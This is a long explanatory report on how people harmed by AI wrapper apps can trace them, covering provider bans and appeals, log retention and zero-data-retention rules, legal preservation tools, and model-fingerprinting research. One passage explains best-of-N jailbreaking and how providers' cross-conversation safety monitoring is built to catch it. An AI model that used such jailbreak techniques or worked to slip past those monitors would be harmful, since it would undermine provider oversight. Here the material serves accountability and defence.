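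Networks of fake accounts are another likely cause of the 11.4 million bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell Claude in China, including to AI laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic bans an account, a new one replaces it. If each account were banned once and never replaced, 11.4 million bans would require 570 networks of that size. But replacement accounts can be banned too, so far fewer networks could produce the same number.

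The appeal rate suggests that fake accounts explain only part of the surge in bans. Someone who runs thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal when one closes, so a surge made up mainly of such accounts should have lowered the rate. It fell only from 3.6% to 3.5%. Unless the networks were filing appeals automatically, many of the additional bans probably fell on people who wanted their accounts back.

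Several other explanations for the increase in bans fit less well. In its report for early 2025, Anthropic described bans only for breaking its usage policy. Its next report added violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. That wording already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025, so it can't by itself explain the later increase. The identity checks reported in June 2026 came too late to explain most of the increase. Child abuse material can account for only a small part of it, since Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026.

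Anthropic's totals don't separate API deployers from people who use Claude directly, so the 11.4 million could include thousands of wrapper apps or very few. They also don't separate spam from fraud or weapons research. Because the totals count accounts, a suspended company might be counted once or once per employee.

Very few bans can have led the authorities to the account holder. In the second half of 2025, governments sent Anthropic 22 demands for user data, covering at most 63 accounts, and it provided data in nine cases. The company says agencies should go directly to the customer where possible. This rule is reasonable for protecting an established business's data, but it doesn't help when the customer is a wrapper app that has closed.

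### What other companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. Two of these cover enforcement of the usage policy, one for the process and the other for how often the company takes action.

| Group | Companies, with selected total scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 |
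| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek (32), Meta, Alibaba (26) | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 |

These totals are only a rough guide to enforcement, because the other 98 indicators cover subjects ranging from training data to water use. OpenAI scored on only two indicators where Anthropic did not, its rewards for finding bugs and its policy on retaining and deleting data. Neither concerns enforcement, so Anthropic did at least as well as OpenAI on the two enforcement indicators.

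xAI, whose Grok model powered at least one nudify app, tied for last place. A low score doesn't prove that a company enforces its rules badly, since the index measures what companies disclose, but it does leave outsiders with little to check.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of that fall reflects tougher indicators, but companies also cooperated less. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic did not submit one, so the researchers compiled its information themselves.

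### The case for strict enforcement, and its mistakes

The revenue figures in Anthropic's IPO filing are a good argument for stricter enforcement. Customers that Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policy or commercial terms brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of $33.2 billion. Anthropic records this money "before restricting or terminating their access", according to the filing as quoted in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (van Ess, 2026).

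Not all of this money came from harmful apps. A company in an unsupported region that used Claude to write ordinary software would also break the terms. A provider earns money from a rule-breaking customer until it cuts the customer off, so it has a financial reason to act slowly. Anthropic appears to be acting against that interest. It expanded its detection systems in August and September 2026 and told investors that enforcement could reduce its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). It also warned that banned users could return through replacement accounts.

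Victims can lose more money while a provider waits to act. At the rate the dating studio was messaging people through its personas, it would have sent more than a million more messages during a seven-day warning period. A warning also gives a fraudster time to move the app to another provider.

A mistaken ban can also do serious harm. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post from April 2026, alpinisme says that about 70 people at their agricultural technology company woke up to find their Claude accounts suspended. Each received an email with a link to an appeal form, so alpinisme at first assumed the ban was personal. The company's administrators had received no warning either, and nobody had answered the appeal when the post appeared. This is one anonymous report, and it doesn't include Anthropic's side. A similar suspension of a deployer's API account would shut down its product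 for every customer.

*Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately* raises a related concern that a ban may affect a company's access, appeals and billing separately. The person who receives the appeal link may not be the one who manages the account or pays for it.

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. It probably made more mistakes than that, because most banned users didn't appeal. If the bans that nobody appealed had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million people would have lost accounts unfairly. That estimate is almost certainly too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but nobody outside Anthropic can produce a better one.

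A low reversal rate is equally hard to interpret. The campaign group No AI Lockout cites the 3.3% rate for late 2025 and argues that users need "a real review, a real reason, and a way back". Reviewers who reject 97% of appeals may be right nearly every time, or they may be approving automated decisions without much thought. The rise to 10.6% could mean Anthropic made more mistakes or got better at correcting them. An independent review of a few hundred rejected appeals would show which explanation is more accurate.

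Providers could reasonably treat customers differently according to how much they know about them. A registered company with years of payments and a telephone number should normally get a warning and a reason before it loses access, because the provider can easily find it later if it ignores the warning. An account opened last week with a prepaid card offers no such assurance, so fast suspension makes more sense. This policy would also reward honest deployers for identifying themselves. Immediate danger should override the distinction, as it probably did with FoloToy.

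### Should providers have to treat customers neutrally?

A provider can also cut off a customer that has broken no rule. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes the case of Windsurf, a coding app that relied heavily on Claude. In May 2025, reporters learned that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end the company's direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code.

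Another company bought Windsurf after the OpenAI purchase fell through, and the app later offered Claude again. Ramzanali and Rajan still see a danger for any start-up whose supplier may become its competitor. In the survey they cite, three companies accounted for 88% of spending on model APIs, and Anthropic alone accounted for 40%.

One proposal is a US law modelled on the rules for telephone and broadband companies. It would bar a model provider from unreasonably discriminating between similarly situated customers in price, speed or access, and from favouring its own apps. The provider could still offer different levels of service at different prices. It would also have to publish its policies on denying service, which would help wrongly banned deployers even if they had no competitor to complain about.

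The proposal is meant to allow action against fraud, illegal activity and security risks, so in principle it wouldn't protect a romance scammer. But the sample legislation needs redrafting on this point. Its last exception provides that nothing in the law requires a provider to protect against fraudulent or illegal activity, whereas Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intend to let providers do so. A banned scammer's lawyer could argue that the exception, as written, doesn't apply.

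Lawful conduct that a usage policy forbids would be harder to judge. Delphi's Dean Phillips chatbot broke OpenAI's ban on political campaigning, but campaigning is legal. Under a neutrality law, OpenAI could probably defend the suspension if it enforced the ban against every candidate's chatbot, but it would struggle to defend it if it had ignored another candidate's supplier. Having to show consistent enforcement seems a fair burden for a company that sells to both suppliers, although a small provider might find it expensive.

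User identifiers could also help a provider act against competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan report that in January 2026 Anthropic restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, a coding app, without cutting off Cursor itself. A provider could single out a rival with the same safety identifiers and user profiles that help it single out an abusive end user. Accurate passthrough profiles would also give Anthropic a list of a reseller's business customers, some of whom it might want to serve directly. The draft law would forbid providers from using confidential information from a customer's app to compete with that app. A similar promise in the API contract would give resellers less reason to leave the name field empty.

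## Log retention at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

When a wrapper app closes, its conversations may be deleted along with its server, and the model provider may have the only complete copy of what the model wrote. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally delete that copy within two months. They probably keep account and payment records much longer, so someone who complains late may be able to find out who ran the app but not what the model wrote to its users.

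### What each provider keeps

| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days; at least 30 days for the strongest models | 55 days |
| Flagged prompts and answers | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm, with no stated maximum | Up to 2 years | No separate period in its monitoring policy |
| Classifier scores | Up to 30 days, in the same log | Up to 7 years for flagged conversations | No period in its monitoring policy |
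| Account and billing data | No period in its data rules | No period in its retention policy | No period in its monitoring policy |

OpenAI's figures come from its published data rules for developers. Anthropic's come mainly from *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, its policy for business customers, and Google's from *Additional usage policies*.

OpenAI's abuse-monitoring log can contain prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI may keep the log past 30 days if the law requires it, or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. It could use that exception to save the records of an app that had hurt someone, but it decides itself when to do so. Google logs the prompts, any context sent with them and the answers, and authorised employees may read whatever its systems flag.

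Anthropic's two published descriptions of how long it keeps ordinary API conversations seem to conflict. Its commercial policy gives the 30-day limit, but *API and data retention*, a developer page that covers models released in November 2026, describes prompts and outputs as "not retained by default" except with Anthropic's strongest models. The commercial policy should take precedence, because Anthropic refers developers to it for the standard rules and calls the 30-day setting in its developer console "Standard data retention". The "not retained" sentence probably doesn't describe safety logs, because it appears in a passage about what individual API features need to store. An investigator should assume that Anthropic may have an ordinary conversation for up to 30 days, though Anthropic doesn't promise to keep it that long.

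Some API features store text separately from the safety log and can keep it much longer. If a deployer uses OpenAI's conversations feature to keep track of a chat, OpenAI stores the chat until the deployer deletes it. Anthropic does the same with uploaded files that have no expiry date, and with the transcripts of agents it hosts. However, OpenAI keeps no log when it transcribes speech, so a talking toy that used this service would leave no recording of the child with OpenAI. OpenAI would normally still log the text that the toy then sent to a chat model.

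Log retention also depends on how a deployer reaches the model. A deployer can access Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. Amazon handles Bedrock data under its own retention rules, so an investigator would need to request those logs from Amazon rather than Anthropic.

OpenAI classes billing information, account details and usage statistics as "system data", which contains no prompts or answers. Tax and accounting laws usually require companies to keep payment records for several years. A provider can therefore probably identify an account's cardholder long after it has deleted the conversations.

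### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider doesn't store prompts and answers after replying. Banks and hospitals want this because text that a provider never stored can't leak from the provider or turn up in someone else's lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic approve customers for ZDR individually. A developer who opened an account yesterday to launch a horoscope app is unlikely to have it, but an established companion-app company might.

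OpenAI and Anthropic both make exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, and it keeps any image its classifier flags so that an employee can review it. US law requires providers to report apparent material of this kind. After written notice, OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Under this arrangement, which it calls Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep and read whatever its classifiers flag.

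Anthropic's main exception is broader. If its automated systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years, even when the customer has ZDR. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers. So if a ZDR customer's app gives dangerous advice and a classifier flags it, Anthropic may still have the conversation a year later, while OpenAI normally would not.

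A deployer with ZDR may also not notice that the provider is storing some of its data. Anthropic lets ZDR customers use features that need storage, such as its file service, and keeps that data under the feature's own rules. OpenAI offers an arrangement weaker than ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps text out of the abuse log but lets features store it. A deployer with only this arrangement might wrongly tell users that the provider keeps nothing.

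### The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's strongest models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The first were Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, and by November Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six. The rule applied wherever the models were sold, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) had to switch on retention for part of its account or go without the new models.

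Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. A classifier that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it may never detect the pattern. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, the automated systems flag it, and the system records every access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

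Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic had expected resistance, writing in an August risk report that the retention rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

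OpenAI took a different approach from Anthropic. On 19 August, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read the text. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that checking one request at a time was no longer enough. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, told reporters that someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about what security tools can detect in another.

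*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, describes how the system works for a customer with zero data retention (ZDR).

1. A classifier refers an exchange for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to cloud storage that the customer controls. The file expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete the file sooner.
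3. Automated software examines related exchanges together.
4. If it finds a problem, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the stored file, but no copy of the text.

The customer receives the full alert and can share the conversation with OpenAI, for instance to appeal a suspension. OpenAI began introducing the system on 22 September.

By then Anthropic had relaxed its own rule. On 1 September it announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and gave eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models until the system was ready. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the public beta in November. Customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, and Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. When Anthropic's software detects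 a threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers, for the customer's security team.

### What these systems leave for an investigator

Under Anthropic's June rule, police with a warrant could get the text from Anthropic or its cloud partner for at least 30 days, and possibly for two years if a classifier had flagged it. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI could confirm that it had received a severe alert about a customer on a certain date, but police would have to get the text from the customer. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the industry analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia similarly said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. He added that OpenAI's system is not a forensic record and that OpenAI had never claimed it was.

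This division works well when the customer is a victim. Anthropic's system looks for signs of stolen credentials, so a company whose API key had been stolen, like those in Microsoft's Storm-2139 case, could get a warning and would have the evidence in its own storage. When the customer is the wrongdoer, it leaves the evidence with the person who has the most reason to destroy it. The customer may also hold an encryption key that OpenAI needs to read the stored files, so losing that key would make them unreadable even if an investigator found them.

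Anthropic and OpenAI offer these systems only to eligible customers, so they are unlikely to approve a romance scammer. Anthropic developed its version with more than 100 customers, including large banks. More realistically, an honest start-up could run out of money, stop paying for its cloud storage and lose the safety records. Anthropic also lets the makers of some products built on Claude extend ZDR to their own business customers, so an investigator may need records from one more company.

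The dispute hardly affected the smallest wrapper apps, because their deployers use standard accounts, for which OpenAI and Anthropic already stored conversations for up to 30 days. Routine deletion at the end of that period is a greater obstacle to accountability for these apps.

### An exchange on 10 March and a complaint on 5 May

Suppose a diet-coaching app tells a woman on 10 March that she can safely fast for three weeks. The operator closes the app on 25 March. She is in hospital for part of April, and her complaint reaches the model provider on 5 May.

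OpenAI or Anthropic would have kept a log of the conversation for 30 days, until 9 April, so she is 26 days too late. Google would have kept one for 55 days, until 4 May, so she is one day too late.

| What happened before 5 May | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Log ended by 9 April | Log ended by 9 April | Log ended on 4 May |
| A classifier flagged the exchange | Text may survive, with no fixed period | Text may survive for two years from 10 March and scores for seven | No longer period in its monitoring policy |
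| The app had ZDR | No text | No text unless a classifier flagged it; classifier results remain | Monitoring policy doesn't mention ZDR |
| Police sent a preservation request on 1 April | Copy available until 30 June | Copy available until 30 June | Copy available until 30 June |

The second row applies only if a classifier flagged the advice as dangerous. A request to build a weapon is fairly easy to recognise, but an encouraging answer about fasting looks much like the rest of a diet app's traffic. If the classifier didn't flag it, Anthropic's two-year period does not apply, and the woman's complaint comes too late to change that.

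Private Safety Processing would not have helped either, because even if a classifier had referred the exchange, the encrypted copy in the operator's storage would also have expired on 9 April. Anthropic's version also has the 30-day period. OpenAI might still have a record of an alert, which would support her account but not prove what the app told her.

The last row shows a case in which another user had already gone to the police, who asked the provider on 1 April to preserve the deployer's account for 90 days while they applied for a warrant. The provider still had the conversation and saved a copy. When the woman complains on 5 May, the police have eight weeks left to get the copy. A first request on 10 April would probably have been too late for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google would still have had the text.

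Her chat could also still exist on 5 May if the app used OpenAI's conversations feature and the operator abandoned the account. But if the operator ended its agreement with OpenAI on 25 March, OpenAI would normally have to delete the operator's content by 24 April.

In most versions of this example, the provider can still find out who paid for the account. It may have trouble connecting her to that account, especially if the app served thousands of people and sent no safety identifier. Her best evidence of the advice is probably a screenshot on her phone, which she should save with the date before deleting the app.

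### Preservation requests, warrants and subpoenas

The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, lets a government agency require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days. The agency can renew the request for another 90 days. The agency doesn't need a judge's permission, because the provider only sets the records aside and doesn't hand them over. A request can't recover text the provider has already deleted, and it doesn't require the provider to save future conversations.

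The agency needs further legal authority to see the records. US police normally need a search warrant to get content from Anthropic, meaning prompts and answers, but a subpoena or court order can be enough for other account information, such as a name or email address. Anthropic may disclose data without any of these in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

Agencies rarely used these powers against Anthropic in the second half of 2025. They made 22 demands for user data, only two of them for content, and Anthropic provided data in both of those cases. It also received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts, and no emergency requests.

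Anthropic tells users about government requests for their data unless it believes the law forbids this or the situation is extraordinary. This notice gives an innocent customer a chance to object. It could also warn a fraudulent deployer, so police may need a court order that forbids the provider from telling anyone about the request.

The injured woman has fewer options than the police. She cannot use the 90-day preservation rule, which is only for governments. In American courts, a company must generally preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit against itself. She may create this duty by writing to the provider and threatening to sue it, but a letter about the diet app's operator probably wouldn't be enough. She could sue the operator as a John Doe, as Microsoft did, and quickly ask a judge for permission to subpoena the provider.

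That subpoena may get her the operator's name but not the conversation. The Stored Communications Act lets providers disclose account information to private parties but generally forbids them to disclose the content of communications. Courts have repeatedly held that the Act has no exception for civil subpoenas. It allows, but doesn't require, a provider to disclose content with the consent of the sender or recipient. The woman could consent, but the provider would first have to establish that she wrote the message, because the request came from the operator's server.

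It is also unsettled whether the Act covers model APIs. Congress wrote it for email and for companies that stored or processed data on customers' behalf. A judge might decide that it doesn't cover a company that generates new text, in which case she could get the conversation with an ordinary civil subpoena. Either way, she should ask both the operator and the provider for the text, because the Act doesn't stop a court from ordering the operator to produce its own records. In Europe, a claimant in a product liability case may be able to ask a court to order disclosure under the new Product Liability Directive.

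### The New York Times preservation order

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all the output logs it would normally delete, until the court decided otherwise. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that deleted conversations might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

The order covered conversations that users had deleted. According to OpenAI, it applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and to ordinary API customers, so it also covered most wrapper apps that used OpenAI's models. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI said it also didn't affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had never stored their data.

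OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to hundreds of millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit. A ChatGPT user tried to join the case to make a similar argument, but Judge Wang denied the request. In June a more senior judge, Sidney Stein, rejected OpenAI's objections. OpenAI stored the preserved data separately and restricted access to a small legal and security team.

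OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, and Judge Wang formally lifted the order in October. OpenAI still had to keep the conversations it had already saved for the case. If a wrapper app harmed someone in July 2025, a record of the conversation might therefore still exist after the app has shut down. That person would need separate legal authority to get it, because the archive exists for the copyright lawsuit.

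Nobody could tell in advance which deleted conversations would matter to the publishers' case, but a case about a single app would require a far narrower order. A person harmed by a diet app can usually name the app and the date, so a judge could order the provider to preserve one account's logs from one week. This would protect that person's evidence without saving other ChatGPT users' private conversations.

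The case gave companies another reason to ask for ZDR. Judge Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company has addressed whether a court in a lawsuit against the AI company could obtain safety records kept in a customer's own storage.

### Should providers keep logs for longer?

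If all three companies kept ordinary conversations for 90 days, the woman's complaint on 5 May would arrive in time, but many victims would still complain too late. A man may send money to a fake girlfriend for six months before he suspects anything, and a girl may find a nude image of herself a year after someone made it.

Longer retention also increases the privacy risk for people who never complain. If daily traffic stays the same, a provider that keeps logs for 90 days instead of 30 stores three times as much text at any moment, all of which a thief could steal or a court could demand. Some of that text would be very private, like the illnesses that users of the fake dating apps disclosed.

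The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would make a general extension hard to justify, because it lets a company keep identifiable personal data only for as long as the purpose of processing requires. Anthropic could argue that a longer period helps to detect attacks or resolve complaints, but a regulator might ask why 30 days is enough for OpenAI. Anthropic also describes itself as a data processor for its API, so it normally handles personal data on the deployer's instructions and must delete or return it when the service ends. A deployer that has disappeared cannot instruct Anthropic to keep the data longer.

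The GDPR allows a company to keep data it needs for a legal claim. This exception fits a targeted hold much better than a longer retention period for everyone. When a provider suspends a deployer for harming people, it could save that account's recent logs for a year and limit access to a few reviewers. It could do the same for a few days of traffic when a credible complaint names an app and a date. OpenAI's rules already allow longer retention to protect third parties from harm, so they would need little change. Anthropic can already keep content longer to enforce its usage policy.

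Someone could abuse such holds, for example by sending false complaints about a competitor. The damage would be small, because the provider would save records without disclosing them or shutting down the app. The provider would therefore need much weaker evidence to place a hold than to suspend an app.

Providers could also keep some records that contain no conversation text. The time of each request, the account, the model version and the safety identifier take up little space and would help confirm that a particular user was active in the app on 10 March. Such records reveal less than a transcript, but seven years of classifier scores could still show that somebody repeatedly discussed suicide, if an investigator could connect the scores to a person.

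A provider could also keep a hash of each answer. If the woman had saved the app's reply, the provider could hash her copy and check for a match without having stored the text. This would fail if the app had changed even one word or she had copied only part of the answer. Someone with the hashes could also recover short answers by guessing, as they can with hashed email addresses.

None of these records helps a person who complains to the wrong provider. The woman knows the diet app's name, but the app may never have disclosed which company's model it used. If she writes to OpenAI and waits three weeks to learn that the operator was an Anthropic customer, most of the 30 days will have passed.

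## Tests that identify the model behind an app

A person harmed by a wrapper app has a much better chance of tracing it if she can show which provider served it, because only that provider can look up the account and any surviving log. She could easily write to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same day, but each would have to find the app among its customers by a name that may not appear in its records, and the app may have used a fourth company.

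### Ordinary clues

| Clue | What it may show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy | Companies that receive users' data | May name only a category, such as "AI service providers", or be out of date |
| List of subcontractors | The provider's name and what it does | Small consumer apps often don't publish one, and a list may name several providers |
| App-store description | A claim such as "powered by GPT" | It is advertising, and the operator may have changed models since |
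| User's payment record | The app store or the operator's card processor | Doesn't name the model provider |
| Operator's own bills | The provider or gateway it paid | Usually needs a court order or a cooperative bank |

The operator's bills are the most reliable clue and the hardest to get. A privacy policy is easy to read but may name more than one AI company, as Curio's did for its toy rocket. In the EU, a user can ask an operator which companies received her data, and the operator must normally name them, but this works only while the operator is still responding to requests.

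Asking the app which model it runs on is a poor test. The app's hidden instructions can give the model a false name, and many models give the wrong name anyway because their makers trained them on other models' answers. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4 and that an Alibaba model gave DeepMind as its answer.

### Fingerprinting with chosen questions

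Wrong answers can still be useful if each model is wrong in its own way. LLMmap, an early fingerprinting tool, works in three steps.

1. The researchers ran 42 models in simulated apps with different hidden instructions and settings, and recorded their answers to eight questions.
2. They trained a small classifier to recognise each model from its answers.
3. To test an app, an investigator asks it the same eight questions and gives the replies to the classifier.

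A question is good for identifying a model if different models answer it differently but the same model answers it similarly, whatever its instructions. The researchers used harmful requests, ethical questions, sentences that mix languages, and questions about the model's origin. An invented example with three questions and two models shows how such questions tell models apart.

| Question | Model A | Model B | The app |
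|---|---|---|---|
| Who created you? | Names its real developer | Names OpenAI, wrongly | Names OpenAI |
| How do I build a bomb? | Refuses in one line | Refuses and repeats the request | Refuses and repeats the request |
| A greeting in French and Spanish | Replies in French | Replies in English | Replies in French |

The app matches B twice and A once, so B is the better match by a simple count. LLMmap's classifier instead converts each question and answer into a list of numbers and learns from its training examples which differences matter most.

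LLMmap identified the right model 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three. Accuracy fell to 81% for models added to its reference list after training, which matters because companies often release new models. Pasquini and colleagues tested LLMmap only on apps they had simulated. They advise getting the owner's permission before testing a real app, but an owner is unlikely to give it to someone preparing a complaint against them.

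### Comparing samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether a service's answers could plausibly have come from one particular model, rather than a method for choosing among 42 models. The investigator sends the same 25 prompts to the service and to a known copy of the model, collects about ten answers to each prompt from each source, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ.

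Suppose the prompt is "Suggest a breakfast", and the investigator takes two answers from each side and compares them word by word. The known model answers "oats with berries" and "oats with honey", which agree in two positions. The app answers "eggs on toast" and "eggs on rye", which also agree in two. No answer from one side agrees with any from the other. To get the distance, the investigator adds the average agreement within each group and subtracts twice the average agreement between the groups:

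2 + 2 − (2 × 0) = 4

If the app had answered "oats with honey" and "oats with nuts", the average agreement between the groups would have been 2.25. The distance would then be 2 + 2 − 4.5 = −0.5, so there would be no sign of a difference.

Even a distance of 4 could be due to chance. To check, the investigator shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and counts how often the distance is at least 4. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, so this example is too small to rule out chance, but a test with about 250 answers on each side can.

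The test detected every replacement of one model with another, except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three in four. For subtler changes, such as compressing a model to save money, the median detection rate was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar.

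A wrapper app is harder to test this way than a service that sells plain access to a model. The app's hidden instructions change its answers, so the test may show a difference even when the investigator has guessed the right model.

### Shadow APIs that sell one model under another's name

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used both methods to investigate "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models from each of three services in depth, including versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

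LLMmap identified a different model from the one advertised in 11 of the 24 cases. In three more, it matched the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. Two services claimed to sell GPT-5 but appeared to serve GLM-4-9B, a small free model from China. To check their methods, the researchers built six services of their own, three of which secretly substituted another model. LLMmap was right 96% of the time and Model Equality Testing 88%, mainly because Model Equality Testing missed 19% of the substitutions.

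These failures would matter less to a harmed user than to a researcher. In seven of the 11, the apparent substitute came from the same company as the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The other four pointed to a different company, but all four involved models that anyone can download, so the model's developer might have no log of the conversation.

Even if a shadow API serves the model it advertises, the model provider's records may identify only the shadow API, as with any gateway that sends requests under its own key. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and that four of the 17 had closed by the time they wrote the paper.

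The seller can also make a genuine model worse. All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 84% through Google. The researchers suspect the sellers reduced the model's thinking time to save money. If a medical app gave bad advice through such a service, a fingerprint test would correctly identify Google's model, but the seller might be at fault.

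### Apps with hidden instructions

LLMmap did much worse in a recent test on apps with long hidden instructions. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) ran 12 models under each of 18 sets of instructions, many from real chatbots, and tested whether identification methods could pick the right model from 27 candidates.

| Method | Right model ranked first |
|---|---|
| AdaptPrint | 80.6% |
| ZeroPrint, which uses coding questions | 48.1% |
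| LLMmap | 36.6% |
| Model Equality Testing | 7.5% |

An app may reject questions from a fixed list because they are off-topic. One that gives shopping advice may refuse to discuss who created it, and a filter for off-topic questions rejected 133 of LLMmap's 144 attempts. AdaptPrint instead asks about the app's own subject, so it might ask a diet app for a week of cheap meals without nuts. It then makes three comparisons.

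1. **The answer.** Each candidate model gets the same question, and the software compares its answer with the app's.
2. **The continuation.** Each candidate gets the first part of the app's answer and continues it. The software compares the result with what the app actually wrote.
3. **A follow-up.** The app and the candidates all get the conversation so far and a further question.

The software scores each pair of texts for similar meaning and shared phrases, then picks the candidate with the highest total. Testing one app with three starting questions cost about four cents. If the top two candidates have nearly the same score, the software can return "none of these", which reduces the risk of naming an uninvolved provider.

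Part of AdaptPrint's lead came from its reference answers, which were collected under different hidden instructions. When the other methods could also use such answers, ZeroPrint reached 78.2% and LLMmap 57.4%, compared with 87.0% for AdaptPrint with 12 candidates. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap traced only 5 of 22 models to the right parent model.

AdaptPrint's results may not apply to the apps a victim is likely to have used. The 27 candidate models included none from Anthropic or xAI, and the only public chatbot in the study was a programming assistant on the website Poe that was openly based on GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues also warn that the method is less reliable when an app sends different questions to different models.

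Identifying the model doesn't always show which company to ask for the log. In Gao and colleagues' study, nine companies offered Llama models, and none of them was Meta. An app can also reach Claude through Amazon. A fingerprint can therefore shorten the list of companies to contact, but it is weak evidence for suing one of them.

### When the app has closed

All these methods require sending new questions to a running app. The diet app in the example closed on 25 March, so it was too late to test it when the woman complained on 5 May. Even a test run before the app closed would not have shown whether it had switched models earlier.

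*Say Shibboleth* (2026) distinguishes this active fingerprinting from passive fingerprinting, which uses only text that a model has already produced. Two of AdaptPrint's three comparisons might work passively. If the woman had saved her question and the app's full answer, an investigator could give the question to several models, or ask them to continue the first half of the answer. Using those two comparisons together, Li and colleagues identified the right model 73.6% of the time in their experiment. However, they had the answers to three carefully designed questions, and accuracy fell sharply when they used an ordinary coding question instead. Accuracy would probably be even lower with a single screenshot, and the provider may have retired the model by the time an investigator runs the comparisons.

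### Watermarks and provenance labels

A saved text or picture may also carry a mark that its provider added deliberately. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself. A provenance label, such as the Content Credentials used by OpenAI, is signed information attached to the file. EU law has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code on how to comply. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*, and nobody has to mark older content retroactively.

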